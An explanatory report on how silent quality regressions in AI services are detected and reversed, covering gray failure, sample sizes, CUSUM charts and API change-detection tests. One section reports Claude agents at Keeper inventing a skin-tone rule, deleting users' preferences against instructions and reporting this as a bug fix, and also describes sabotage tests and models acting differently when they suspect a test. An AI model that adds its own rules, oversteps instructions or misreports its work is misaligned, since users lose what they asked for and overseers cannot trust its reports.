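A gateway could instead send each question to two models and raise an alarm when they disagree. The blog's author found research on this idea but no published account of anyone using it on live traffic with a known rate of false alarms. Healthy models often disagree, since many questions have more than one good answer. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right. The post cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer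 60% of the time.

### Gray failure

Well before chatbots, engineers knew that users notice some faults that monitors miss. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied these faults in Microsoft's cloud service Azure and found them behind most of its incidents. They define a gray failure as one in which at least one user, either a person or another program, finds the system unhealthy while the system's own monitoring finds it healthy.

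In the simplest example, one part of a program handles requests and another sends heartbeats to the monitor. If the first part gets stuck, customers get no service, but the heartbeats continue and the monitor reports that the machine is healthy.

At Azure, some virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their network connection because of faults such as a driver bug. The monitor still recorded them as healthy because it received their heartbeats through a program on the physical machine underneath, not over that connection, so Azure did nothing until a customer reported the problem.

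Huang and colleagues sort the possible situations by who has found a problem.

| | Monitoring finds no problem | Monitoring finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Users find no problem** | No failure | Engineers can act before users suffer, unless it is a false alarm |
| **Users find a problem** | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, which engineers soon repair |

The Claude faults of 2025 were gray failures by this definition, since users complained while Anthropic's tests looked normal. The wrong release dates in Washington fit less well. Before December 2012, neither the prisoners nor the department's staff had found a problem, so those years would count as "no failure" in the table. The classification assumes that people notice when they get bad service, which is reasonable for a lost network connection but not for a wrong calculation.

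Users can also notice a rare fault because they send many requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, a programmer who sends 100 has a 55% chance of getting at least one bad answer. The average over all requests barely moves. (The misrouted Claude requests were not random. Because of the sticky routing, fewer people had bad answers, but those people had more of them.)

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health instead of one heartbeat, sending test requests that imitate real use, and combining reports from many parts of a system. Huang later worked on Panorama, a tool that uses a system's own components as observers. In their 2024 talk *Gray Failure*, Huang and Li showed why a heartbeat gives an engineer so little information. One running program can contain 233 threads, or separate strands of work, and some may have problems while the program appears alive.

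These remedies work when a component can detect bad service, for example because a reply never arrives. A component that receives a fluent wrong answer receives no such signal, so somebody has to find the fault by asking the model questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right.

### How many questions it takes

Scores vary by chance, so a small drop is visible only in a large test. Suppose a company gives one set of tasks to the old version of a model and a different set of the same size to the new one. If the old version succeeds on a share p1 of tasks and the new one on a share p2, each version needs about this many tasks:

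n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.84 comes from two choices. The company accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the drop is real (80% power). In the normal distribution these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84.

For a fall from 70% to 67%, the sum in brackets is 0.21 + 0.2211 = 0.4311. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.03² gives about 3,750 tasks per version. The earlier figure of 1,500 tasks for a fall from 80% to 77% was smaller mainly because it was just large enough for the drop to be twice its standard error. A test of that size would miss the drop about half the time.

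A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to find. Suppose that success on affected requests falls from 70% to 50%. This fall is an assumption, since Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. The table uses the actual shares of affected requests for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025.

| Fault | Overall success after the fault | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
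| Every answer slightly worse | 67% | About 3,750 |
| 0.8% of requests affected | 69.84% | About 1.29 million |
| 16% of requests affected | 66.8% | About 3,300 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so when a fault affects 20 times as many requests, the number of tasks needed to detect it falls by a factor of nearly 400. On these figures, a live test of a few thousand tasks would almost certainly have missed the fault on 5 August but would have had a good chance of finding it in the worst hour on 31 August.

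Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Only the tasks on which the two versions get different results count. Suppose the old version alone succeeds on 6.5% of tasks and the new version alone on 3.5%. The drop is still three points, but about 860 tasks, each run on both versions, are now enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot from run to run, because even an unchanged model will then pass some tasks on one run and fail them on the next.

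### Why a crash needs only a handful of machines

A crash stands out because it is rare on a healthy system. Suppose that one machine in 10,000 normally goes silent in any given minute. If a company has just updated 100 machines, the chance that three or more of them go silent in the same minute by coincidence is about one in six million, so three silent machines are enough to justify an alarm.

Some wrong answers are just as distinctive. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, worked out how many requests an outsider needs to discover that a provider is secretly sending some of them to a different model. If the other model gives answers that the proper one almost never gives, the number of requests is

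m = ln(1/d) / (s × q)

where d is the acceptable chance of missing the fault, s is the share of requests affected and q is the share of affected answers that show the telltale sign. With d at 20%, s at 0.8% and q at 100%, the answer is about 200 requests, compared with 1.29 million tasks in the table. Where no such sign exists, the number grows with the square of 1/s, as it does in the formula for success rates.

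After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. A program can search for a Thai greeting in an English answer, for example, without judging whether the answer is right. But the check works well only if many of the bad answers contain such characters. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests and only one affected answer in 100 contains a strange character, the company needs to search about 20,000 requests to catch the fault, instead of 200. The check would also have missed the misrouting, which produced ordinary but poorer text.

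### Delay or false alarms

The sample-size formula fits a single comparison, such as a test before a release. A company that tests a live model every day has to keep deciding whether a low score is due to chance or a fault. If it reacts to every low score, its engineers will waste time on false alarms and may start to ignore real ones too. But if the company waits until it is certain, users have the fault for longer.

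One way to detect small changes in behaviour is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small shortfalls, so several slightly bad days can trigger an alarm when no single day would.

Suppose a model normally passes 70% of tasks, and the company runs 525 tasks a day. Chance moves the daily score by about two points in either direction. To detect a fall of three points, the company sets a reference level of 68.5, halfway between 70 and 67. Each day it subtracts the score from 68.5 and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero, so that earlier good days don't offset a later fault. The alarm goes off when the total passes 6. In this invented example, a faulty update arrives on day 4.

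| Day | Score | 68.5 minus score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 68 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 70 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 (update) | 67 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 66 | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 69 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 65 | +3.5 | 7.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fourth day of the fault, although day 6 looked almost normal. A rule applied to each day separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would trigger only at a score of about 64 or lower. It would not have triggered during this run, and on average it would take about 11 days to detect a three-point fall.

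The company can choose a different threshold, but a faster alarm means more false ones. A standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold | Time to detect a three-point fall | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 days | About 100 days |
| 6 | 4.7 days | About 450 days |
| 8 | 6 days | About 5.6 years |

A large provider might run 100 such charts for different models, chips and kinds of task. If each chart gave one false alarm every 450 days, the provider would get one every four or five days. Raising the threshold to 8 would reduce this to about one every three weeks, but users would be exposed to each real fault for an extra day or so.

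A chart is slow to detect a tiny effect. Assuming scores fall by 20 points on affected requests, misrouting 0.8% of all requests lowers the daily score by 0.16 points. The chart with a threshold of 6 would take about 290 days to go off, not much sooner than it would by chance. If 16% of requests were misrouted, it would take just over four days.

### When the number moves the wrong way

Thresholds are useful only if the measured quantity gets worse when the service does. The thumbs-up ratings that helped the flattering GPT-4o pass its A/B test improved as the service got worse. Suppose a company had charted such ratings the same way, and flattery had raised approval from 70% to 72%. On an average day the chart would add 68.5 − 72 = −3.5, so the total would stay at or near zero however long the fault lasted. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms on ordinary days without making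 the fault easier to find.

An alarm for unusual rises would go off, but it would also go off after every real improvement, so engineers would still need other evidence to tell a fault from an improvement. For flattery, that evidence could be a test in which users describe bad plans and the correct response is to object, but the company has to think of the fault before it can write such a test.

### Testing whether a model behind an API has changed

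Unlike vendors, customers may not know that an update has happened. Comparing a model's current answers with last week's can at least reveal a change, whether or not the answers got worse.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this into a formal statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer collects two batches of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted version of the model and one from the API. The test pairs up answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. If the API serves the same model, answers from different batches should match about as often as answers from the same batch.

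The test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and about ten answers to each. With a 5% false alarm rate, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included storing the model's weights less precisely to compress it (quantization) and adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made. In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

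Meta's weights are public, so Gao and colleagues could compare the APIs with a reference that the providers did not control. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT can compare new outputs only with their own earlier samples, which may already be affected by the fault.

A detected difference in answers is also only a rough guide to quality. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on programming tasks, the size of the difference between the providers' answers explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

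Later researchers tried to make the tests cheap enough to run all the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the token itself. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

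The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's, so a sudden change would show up within about a day. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change; two declined to give details and two did not reply. Without confirmed cases, the researchers set a very high threshold, 12 standard deviations above the recent average, and probably missed smaller changes. They mention CUSUM charts as an option for later work. The method also needs an API that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

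A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), removed that requirement by finding prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to the minimum, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens disappears from the answers. Each check used three answers to each of five such prompts.

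The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match one to a public record, which showed that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. They counted a change as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days, which prevents false alarms but delays confirmation.

Leshin and colleagues' monitor sends 800 short requests per check and, like a CUSUM chart, adds up evidence from one check to the next. They ran it every hour while altering a model of their own in five ways. It detected four of the changes at the next check, including a switch to a different model and compression of the original. The fifth, a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers, took 18 checks. In real use, the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that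 it had moved the model to other hardware after a machine failed.

A provider can also change the model for only some requests, as happened by accident with Claude. Zhang, Zhang and Qin detect this by requesting random numbers or strings, because each model's answers are skewed in a distinctive way. In trials with commercial models, they typically needed about 64 requests to detect a substitute that answered 5% of requests, and eight when it answered 40%. If this pattern continued down to 0.8%, about 400 requests would be enough.

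That estimate is probably much too low for the Claude fault. The test was unreliable for 54 of the 272 pairs tested because the substitute was too similar to the original, and a misrouted Claude request presumably reached the same model on a badly configured server.

Some changes are too small for existing tests to detect reliably. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, a 2025 paper, none of three tests could reliably tell two of the models tested from versions of them compressed to 8 bits per weight.

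A customer also needs to repeat the test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. They warn that an endpoint that passes once may serve something else later. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that when companies must document the AI they use, their paperwork may describe a model the provider no longer serves.

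### What these tests would have caught

The Claude server faults of 2025 were unannounced changes, which the tests were designed to detect. A daily check might have found the token-selection fault within days, though nobody has published such a check from that time.

The tests would have added little in the other cases. OpenAI's chief executive himself announced the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, so users already knew that the model had changed and needed to know whether it was worse. The three faults of 2026 did not affect companies that used Claude's models through the API, so a test there would have correctly found no change.

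After detecting a change in behaviour, developers still have to find its cause. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that gives the probability that a model has changed but cannot determine why an application behaves differently. If the test indicates a change, developers whose product has started to misbehave can check the model first.

Customers again need questions with known answers to find out whether a model has got worse. LiveNerf, a public tracker described in the techtrenches.dev post, has run the same 78 hard questions on Claude Opus 5.5 through Claude Code every day, with a second model as a control. It had found no change by 23 October 2026. But one day's score on 78 questions has a standard error of up to 5.7 points, so the tracker needs many days of data to detect a three-point fall. It also uses a fixed effort level, so it would have missed the lowering of the default effort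 level in March 2026.

### When a staged rollout limits the harm

During a soak period, only a small "canary" group of users has a change. This reduces the harm only if the fault appears and the vendor detects it before the soak ends, so the soak has to last longer than the time the fault takes to appear plus the time the test needs to detect it.

Most crashes take little time to detect. If CrowdStrike had first sent its July 2024 file to one in a thousand of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed. Waiting half an hour before sending it to the rest would probably have been enough to catch the fault, because the event that triggered the crash was so routine.

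A behavioural regression takes much longer to detect. Suppose a vendor gives an update to 1% of users and can grade 500 answers a day from that group and 500 from everyone else. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 70% to 67% takes about 3,750 answers from each group, or seven and a half days of grading. If the vendor waited only 24 hours before releasing the update to everyone, it would have about a 17% chance of detecting the fall first.

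Waiting the full eight days would do little harm by comparison, because a faulty update released to 1% of users for that long produces as many bad answers as about two hours of full release. The main drawback is delay, since every good update would have to wait eight days too. Grading more answers shortens the wait, but enlarging the canary group without grading more answers does not.

A soak can also end before the fault has a measurable effect. A longer soak for Google's faulty code would have helped only if someone had happened to make the triggering policy change while the code was still in a few regions. Anthropic's misrouting stayed at a low level for more than three weeks, so even a three-week soak would have ended before the fault became large enough to measure.

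Anthropic's canary releases failed to catch the 2025 faults, and the company later admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was also a staged rollout, and a longer test would probably have collected more thumbs-up ratings without revealing the change in behaviour.

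## Which signals bring each kind of fault to light, and how far can they be trusted?

When an update makes answers worse but the vendor's monitoring metrics stay normal, the vendor has to find out from people or from tests that grade the answers. These signals arrive later than an alert, and some are false alarms.

### The order in which signals arrive

After a large crash, the signals arrive within hours and are mostly consistent. Automated alerts usually come first, and OpenAI's fired three minutes before customers felt the outage of December 2024. Customers' own monitors come next, as GitLab's did about 21 minutes after Google's policy change in June 2025. Support calls, social media posts and reports on outage trackers (sites where users log problems) follow once people have ruled out a problem with their computer. By the time anyone writes a detailed bug report, the vendor already knows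 about the crash, so the report can only help it find the cause.

The order is less regular after a behavioural regression. The vendor's evaluations and testers can catch it before release, but an evaluation finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Users can press thumbs-down as soon as the update is out. Complaints on social media tend to follow within days. Detailed bug reports can take weeks, because somebody has to collect enough bad answers to show a pattern.

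The lower default effort in Claude Code is the example with the clearest dates. Anthropic released the change on 4 March 2026 and received the most detailed outside report on the decline 29 days later, on 2 April. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) appeared on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic began to reverse the change.

| Signal | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
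|---|---|---|
| Machine alert | That a count, such as errors per minute, passed its limit, and when | Whether answers that arrive normally are right |
| Outage tracker | That many people have trouble at the same time | Whose fault it is, or whether answers got slightly worse |
| Support call | What happened to one customer, and when | How many others have the same problem |
| Thumbs-down rating | Which answers people disliked | Whether those answers were wrong |
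| Social media post | That some users are unhappy, and why | Whether anything changed |
| Detailed bug report | A pattern in one user's records that the vendor can check | Whether other users have it, and often the cause |
| Customer's own test | A change on the tasks that the customer cares about | The cause, or a small change if the test is short |
| Vendor evaluation | A lower score on a fixed set of tasks | Faults outside those tasks, or outside the vendor's own setup |
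| Press report | What the vendor says when a journalist asks | Much about the fault that users had not already posted |

Press reports can still be useful, because a journalist's question may lead a company to make a public statement. In April 2026 Anthropic told Axios that it had changed the default reasoning level in Claude Code, but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

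Customers' tests can mislead as badly as complaints if the results are compared carelessly, even though tests look more objective. A score can fall because the questions are harder, even if the model hasn't changed. During the same weeks, the testing platform BridgeBench reported that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to TechDefused, the outside researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that the scores had moved only modestly on the tasks that could be compared directly.

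### One engineer's 6,852 sessions

Stella Laurenzo's report of 2 April contained far more data than any other complaint. Laurenzo, whom VentureBeat describes as a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed it as an issue on GitHub, where developers collect bug reports. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), contains the full text.

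Claude produced the analysis from logs that Claude Code stores on the user's computer. The logs covered 30 January to 1 April 2026 and contained 234,760 tool calls. They seem to come from one engineer, since the text refers throughout to "the user" and to "my January logs". The main finding was that Claude had started changing code without reading it first.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
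|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Laurenzo's report blamed a reduction in Claude's reasoning. Claude Code began leaving the reasoning out of the stored logs on 5 March, and by 12 March it left out all of it. The length of the missing text could still be estimated, because each block of reasoning carries a code called a signature, and longer blocks have longer signatures. The correlation between the two lengths was 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks that had both the text and the signature. By this estimate, the typical block had about 2,200 characters until 8 February, 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

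Boris Cherny disputed the report's claim that hiding the reasoning had coincided "precisely" with the decline. Posting as bcherny, he wrote that Claude was still reasoning and that Claude Code had only stopped displaying the reasoning, to save time. He suspected that Claude, when analysing its own logs, had taken the missing text to mean that the reasoning hadn't happened.

The report's numbers support Cherny on this point. The estimated length was 560 characters in the first five days of March, before most of the hiding, and 600 once the hiding was complete. It had already fallen in February. Cherny attributed the fall to two changes, adaptive thinking on 9 February and the medium effort default, which he dated to 3 March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a fall in February.

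On 23 April, Anthropic confirmed part of the report. Claude Code had got worse in March, partly because Claude was reasoning less by default. But two of the three faults Anthropic described can explain almost nothing in the logs. The bug that deleted old reasoning began on 26 March, a week before the logs end, and the limit on answer length came two weeks after they end. The third fault, the lower effort setting, overlaps with the logs from 4 March, but by late February the number of files read per edit had already halved and the estimated reasoning had fallen by two thirds. Cherny had pointed to adaptive thinking as a cause of the February fall in reasoning, but Anthropic did not mention it in its April explanation.

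Changes in the engineer's work over the same weeks may explain some of that decline. In February the engineer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in March five to ten or more across ten projects. Somebody supervising ten sessions at once might well interrupt more often and give vaguer instructions. The baseline was also small. Judging by the figures for unread files, there were about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the third.

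Some of the report's most striking numbers are unreliable. It put March's computing cost at 122 times February's, because requests to the model had risen from 1,498 to 119,341. But the February logs contain 5,608 prompts, and a prompt normally causes at least one request, so most of February's requests are probably missing. The report also counted 173 occasions after 8 March, and none before, when a script stopped Claude from giving up on a task too early. The engineer wrote that script in response to the behaviour, so earlier cases may simply have gone uncounted.

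Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic could check the report line by line. Cherny replied with specific changes and dates, and Anthropic restored high effort for business customers five days after Laurenzo filed the issue. The timing suggests she had some influence, though the company had been looking into complaints since early March.

The report also proposed a signal that vendors could collect themselves. When Claude goes wrong, users press Escape or type something like "no, keep going", and a program can count these corrections across all users without anybody reading a conversation. The count would rise even if a fault produced no errors. It would also rise if customers moved to harder work, so a vendor would need to compare customers with and without the update.

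### OpenAI finds several small faults in Codex

OpenAI had received similar complaints the previous autumn, when users said that Codex, its coding assistant, had got worse around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that neither the staff's own use nor the main product statistics had shown any immediate sign of this. The team still announced an investigation in late October, more than five weeks after the launch.

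OpenAI first changed the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a report to the conversation and the exact hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 internal switches that could make one user's Codex behave differently from another's.

By 31 October the team had found no single large cause, but it had found several small ones:

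- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Engineers found it by running evaluations on each type of hardware and by modelling which conditions made users more likely to stop using Codex.
- When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary and carries on, which OpenAI calls compaction. Answers got worse each time this happened in a session, and users were in more such sessions than before.
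- A bug in choosing tokens sometimes made Codex switch languages in mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.
- When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote a new one, which could lose work if something interrupted it.

The users were partly right, since their complaints led the engineers to several of these faults, but they had described different problems as one. Some of what they noticed may not have been a fault in an update. Codex users had been connecting more outside tools to it, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups.

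### The slowdown that the investigation missed

A larger fault was already in Codex while OpenAI was investigating. The user who found it, johnzfitch, traced it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security measure in a version released on 1 October 2025. At startup, this version erased certain environment variables, which are settings that tell programs where to find the libraries they need, so any program that Codex then started did not receive them.

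Most users would not have noticed the fault, because their programs found the libraries in the usual places. Other users had installed fast mathematics libraries, or software for running calculations on graphics chips, somewhere else. Their programs couldn't find these and used slower versions without reporting an error. In johnzfitch's test, a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault, about 11 times as long as the 0.239 seconds it took without it. For some work on graphics chips, he puts the slowdown at 100 to 300 times.

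He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. The fault had been live for 100 days. The dates and measurements come from his own page, where he presents the discovery as a sample of his skills. But the page also quotes OpenAI's release notes, which thank him for the "detailed investigation and write-up".

OpenAI's October evaluations compared every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty 0.43, and found no loss of performance. The test machines probably kept their libraries in the usual places, where the fault had no effect. Moving staff to the customers' setup would not have helped unless some of them used the same unusual arrangement of libraries. OpenAI was also timing its own service, but the slow work ran on customers' computers. A monitor can usually detect slowness as easily as a crash, but only on the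 machine where it happens.

The October conclusion that no single cause explained a general decline may still be correct. The slowdown was severe but affected few users. OpenAI had seen Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. The missing libraries could have caused some of those timeouts, but nobody has published a test of this.

### The claim that Claude sabotages work

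In late November 2026, users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work, especially when they were building AI models. KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail* traces the dispute to a 24 November post by Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and Anthropic contractor. Edwin Arbus, from Anthropic's communications team, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work.

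Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes how several of the accusers tested their suspicion. An artist who posts as Astropulse compared two models for drawing game characters. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Arbus objected that the comparison was not side by side, because Neon had started from Claude's work. Astropulse was still collecting his session records when the article appeared.

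A software developer called Wappy had Neon audit 40 days of Claude's work, and Neon classed 142 of 413 changes as "security theater". Wappy had told Neon to look for unnecessary guardrails and nonsense, and an auditor told to do that will find some in most large bodies of code. To interpret the 142, he would have needed a count for similar code by another model or a person, from an auditor who did not know who had written which code.

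The best-documented case comes from Keeper, a matchmaking company. Its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, also began by asking Neon whether Claude had sabotaged the code, but he then published extracts from work logs, messages and the code's history. By his account, staff told Claude in October to keep members' stated preferences about looks, except any that reduced accuracy. One of Claude's helper agents labelled skin tone a protected trait. On 22 October another agent deleted the preferences that mentioned skin tone, and Claude reported this as a bug fix. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

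Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disputed Kozloski's use of the word "silently". Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that the fix dropped those preferences, and the summary for reviewers included a line about it. No person had read all the code, and the company was shipping about a million lines a week.

The logs are good evidence that Claude acted against its instructions, but weak evidence of its intent. Arbus attributed the behaviour to overcaution, saying Claude can become too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. This fits the Keeper sequence, in which one agent's label became a rule for the next. According to RBC-Ukraine, relaying a TechCrunch report, Arbus said the same thing happens in Anthropic's own work. Nobody outside the company has tested his explanation.

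The accusers had some grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic had limited Claude's help with AI research before. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it weakened the model's answers to some requests about building large language models without telling users. It dropped the hidden limits the next day. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's ability in a few areas of AI research during training, and that the company says it does not secretly alter answers afterwards. A user working in those areas could get weaker help than the model's performance elsewhere would suggest. Neither restriction explains the Keeper case, which involved Claude Opus 5.5 and had nothing to do with building language models.

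The nearest independent test covered models older than Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and it used safety research tasks, which differ from ordinary commercial programming. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* summarises the test, in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave four Claude models a chance to undermine the tasks quietly. None did so unprompted. When the testers started a model called Mythos Preview partway through a task that somebody had already begun to sabotage, it continued the sabotage in 7% of cases.

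A new test would also face the problem that a model may suspect it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes their conduct in real use harder to predict. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) measured the effect in a trap environment where the model could take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The study took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but a clean result from a test that a model could recognise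 is now weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Why a model's confession proves little

Several accusers had also questioned Claude about what it had done. One got it to write "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", although Claude added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, argued that such exchanges prove nothing, because a model questioned after a failed session almost always apologises, even when its decision was right.

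A model writes its reply from its training and the text in front of it, so it has no record of what it did in another session unless somebody supplies the logs. It also cannot inspect its own weights to see whether the vendor has changed them. A model is likely to admit a fault if the user's question accuses it of one, but the same model might well give a good defence of its cautious decision if asked why that decision was sensible.

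Even a model's account of reasoning it has just done can be wrong. In Anthropic research that a commenter quoted under Cherny's reply to Laurenzo, researchers gave models hints to the answers and measured how often their written reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In peralice's tests, the numbers Fable 5.2 said its solutions used differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference affected the result.

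Counting a model's admissions of poor work may not show how often it makes errors. In Laurenzo's report, Claude's admissions rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 tool calls, but Claude made them after the user had corrected it, and interruptions rose about twelvefold over the same period. The increase may therefore show only that the user was complaining more.

A model's answer can still be a useful lead. Kozloski's audit led him to a change in the code, which anyone with access could read and run. His evidence is that change and the logs, and it would be just as strong without Neon's use of the word "sabotage".

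### When nobody complains

Users sometimes don't complain about a fault because they like it. People who were flattered by GPT-4o often enjoyed it, and the prisoners in Washington had no reason to question an early release. A vendor that counts complaints would see fewer as such a fault spread. It has to ask the people the fault harms, who may not be its customers.

Other users would object to the change if they knew about it, but they see too few answers to notice. Suppose a model's share of wrong answers doubles from 10% to 20%, and each user asks ten questions. The share of users who get two or more wrong answers then rises from 26% to 62%. A user with two wrong answers can't tell whether the model has got worse or they were just unlucky. The vendor could see the difference by pooling everybody's results, but only if users recognised the wrong answers and reported them.

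Fable 5's hidden limits were harder still to notice. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a researcher could never know whether the limits had affected a given answer. Critics could object within a day because Anthropic had described the limits in the model's safety report. According to Fortune (2026), the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company.

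Professional testers had a related problem with the blocks that Anthropic did announce. Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers could not easily tell which model they were measuring. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, Fable 5 sent every task to Opus 4.8.

Complaints are least likely when a model's answer goes to another program. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customers' emails into "refund", "delivery" and "other". If an update makes the model put some refund requests under "other", the next program accepts the label because it is one of the three allowed. The customer waits longer for a reply and can't know that a model was involved.

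Keeper had the same problem. One member had asked for light skin and blue eyes and marked this as very important, but lost both preferences because the code discarded the whole entry if any part mentioned skin tone. The only sign the member would have seen was some less suitable matches. On 19 November, Claude noted in its logs that one in seven of the members it had sampled no longer had any usable preferences about looks. This was four weeks after the deletion and eight days before Kozloski published his audit. On 20 November, a different agent applied the rule about skin tone to a new task.

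## What decides how long reversal takes once a fault is known?

Once a vendor accepts that something is wrong, it still has to find the cause, decide to reverse the change, and remove it everywhere. The table divides reversal time into these three parts for the faults with precise enough dates. It leaves out CrowdStrike because the company never published when it recognised its fault. The last row covers a habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI's models developed, and draws on OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

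| Fault | Finding the cause | Deciding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash: OpenAI, December 2024 | 3 minutes | No delay reported | Up to 4 h 22 min |
| Crash: Google Cloud, June 2025 | At most 8 minutes | No delay reported | About 30 minutes |
| Crash: Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 h 6 min | No delay reported | 53 minutes |
| Regression: flattering GPT-4o | Not needed | 2 days at most | About 24 hours |
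| Regression: misrouted Claude requests | About a week | No delay reported | 12 to 14 days |
| Regression: deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Over a week | No delay reported | Not published |
| Regression: lower effort in Claude Code | Not needed | 34 days | About two more weeks for some subscribers |
| Regression: goblins | Up to 2 months | About 4 months | Unfinished on 29 April 2026 |

Removing the faulty change was the longest stage in two of the three crashes, and finding the cause was the longest in Cloudflare's. None of the three companies reported any debate about whether to undo the change.

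The slowest step varied more among the regressions. With the deleted reasoning it was the search, with the lower effort setting and the goblins it was the decision, and with the misrouted requests it was removal. Anthropic released the fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September 2025 but only finished rolling it out to its own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September, and to Amazon's by 18 September, presumably because it had to update each platform's servers separately.

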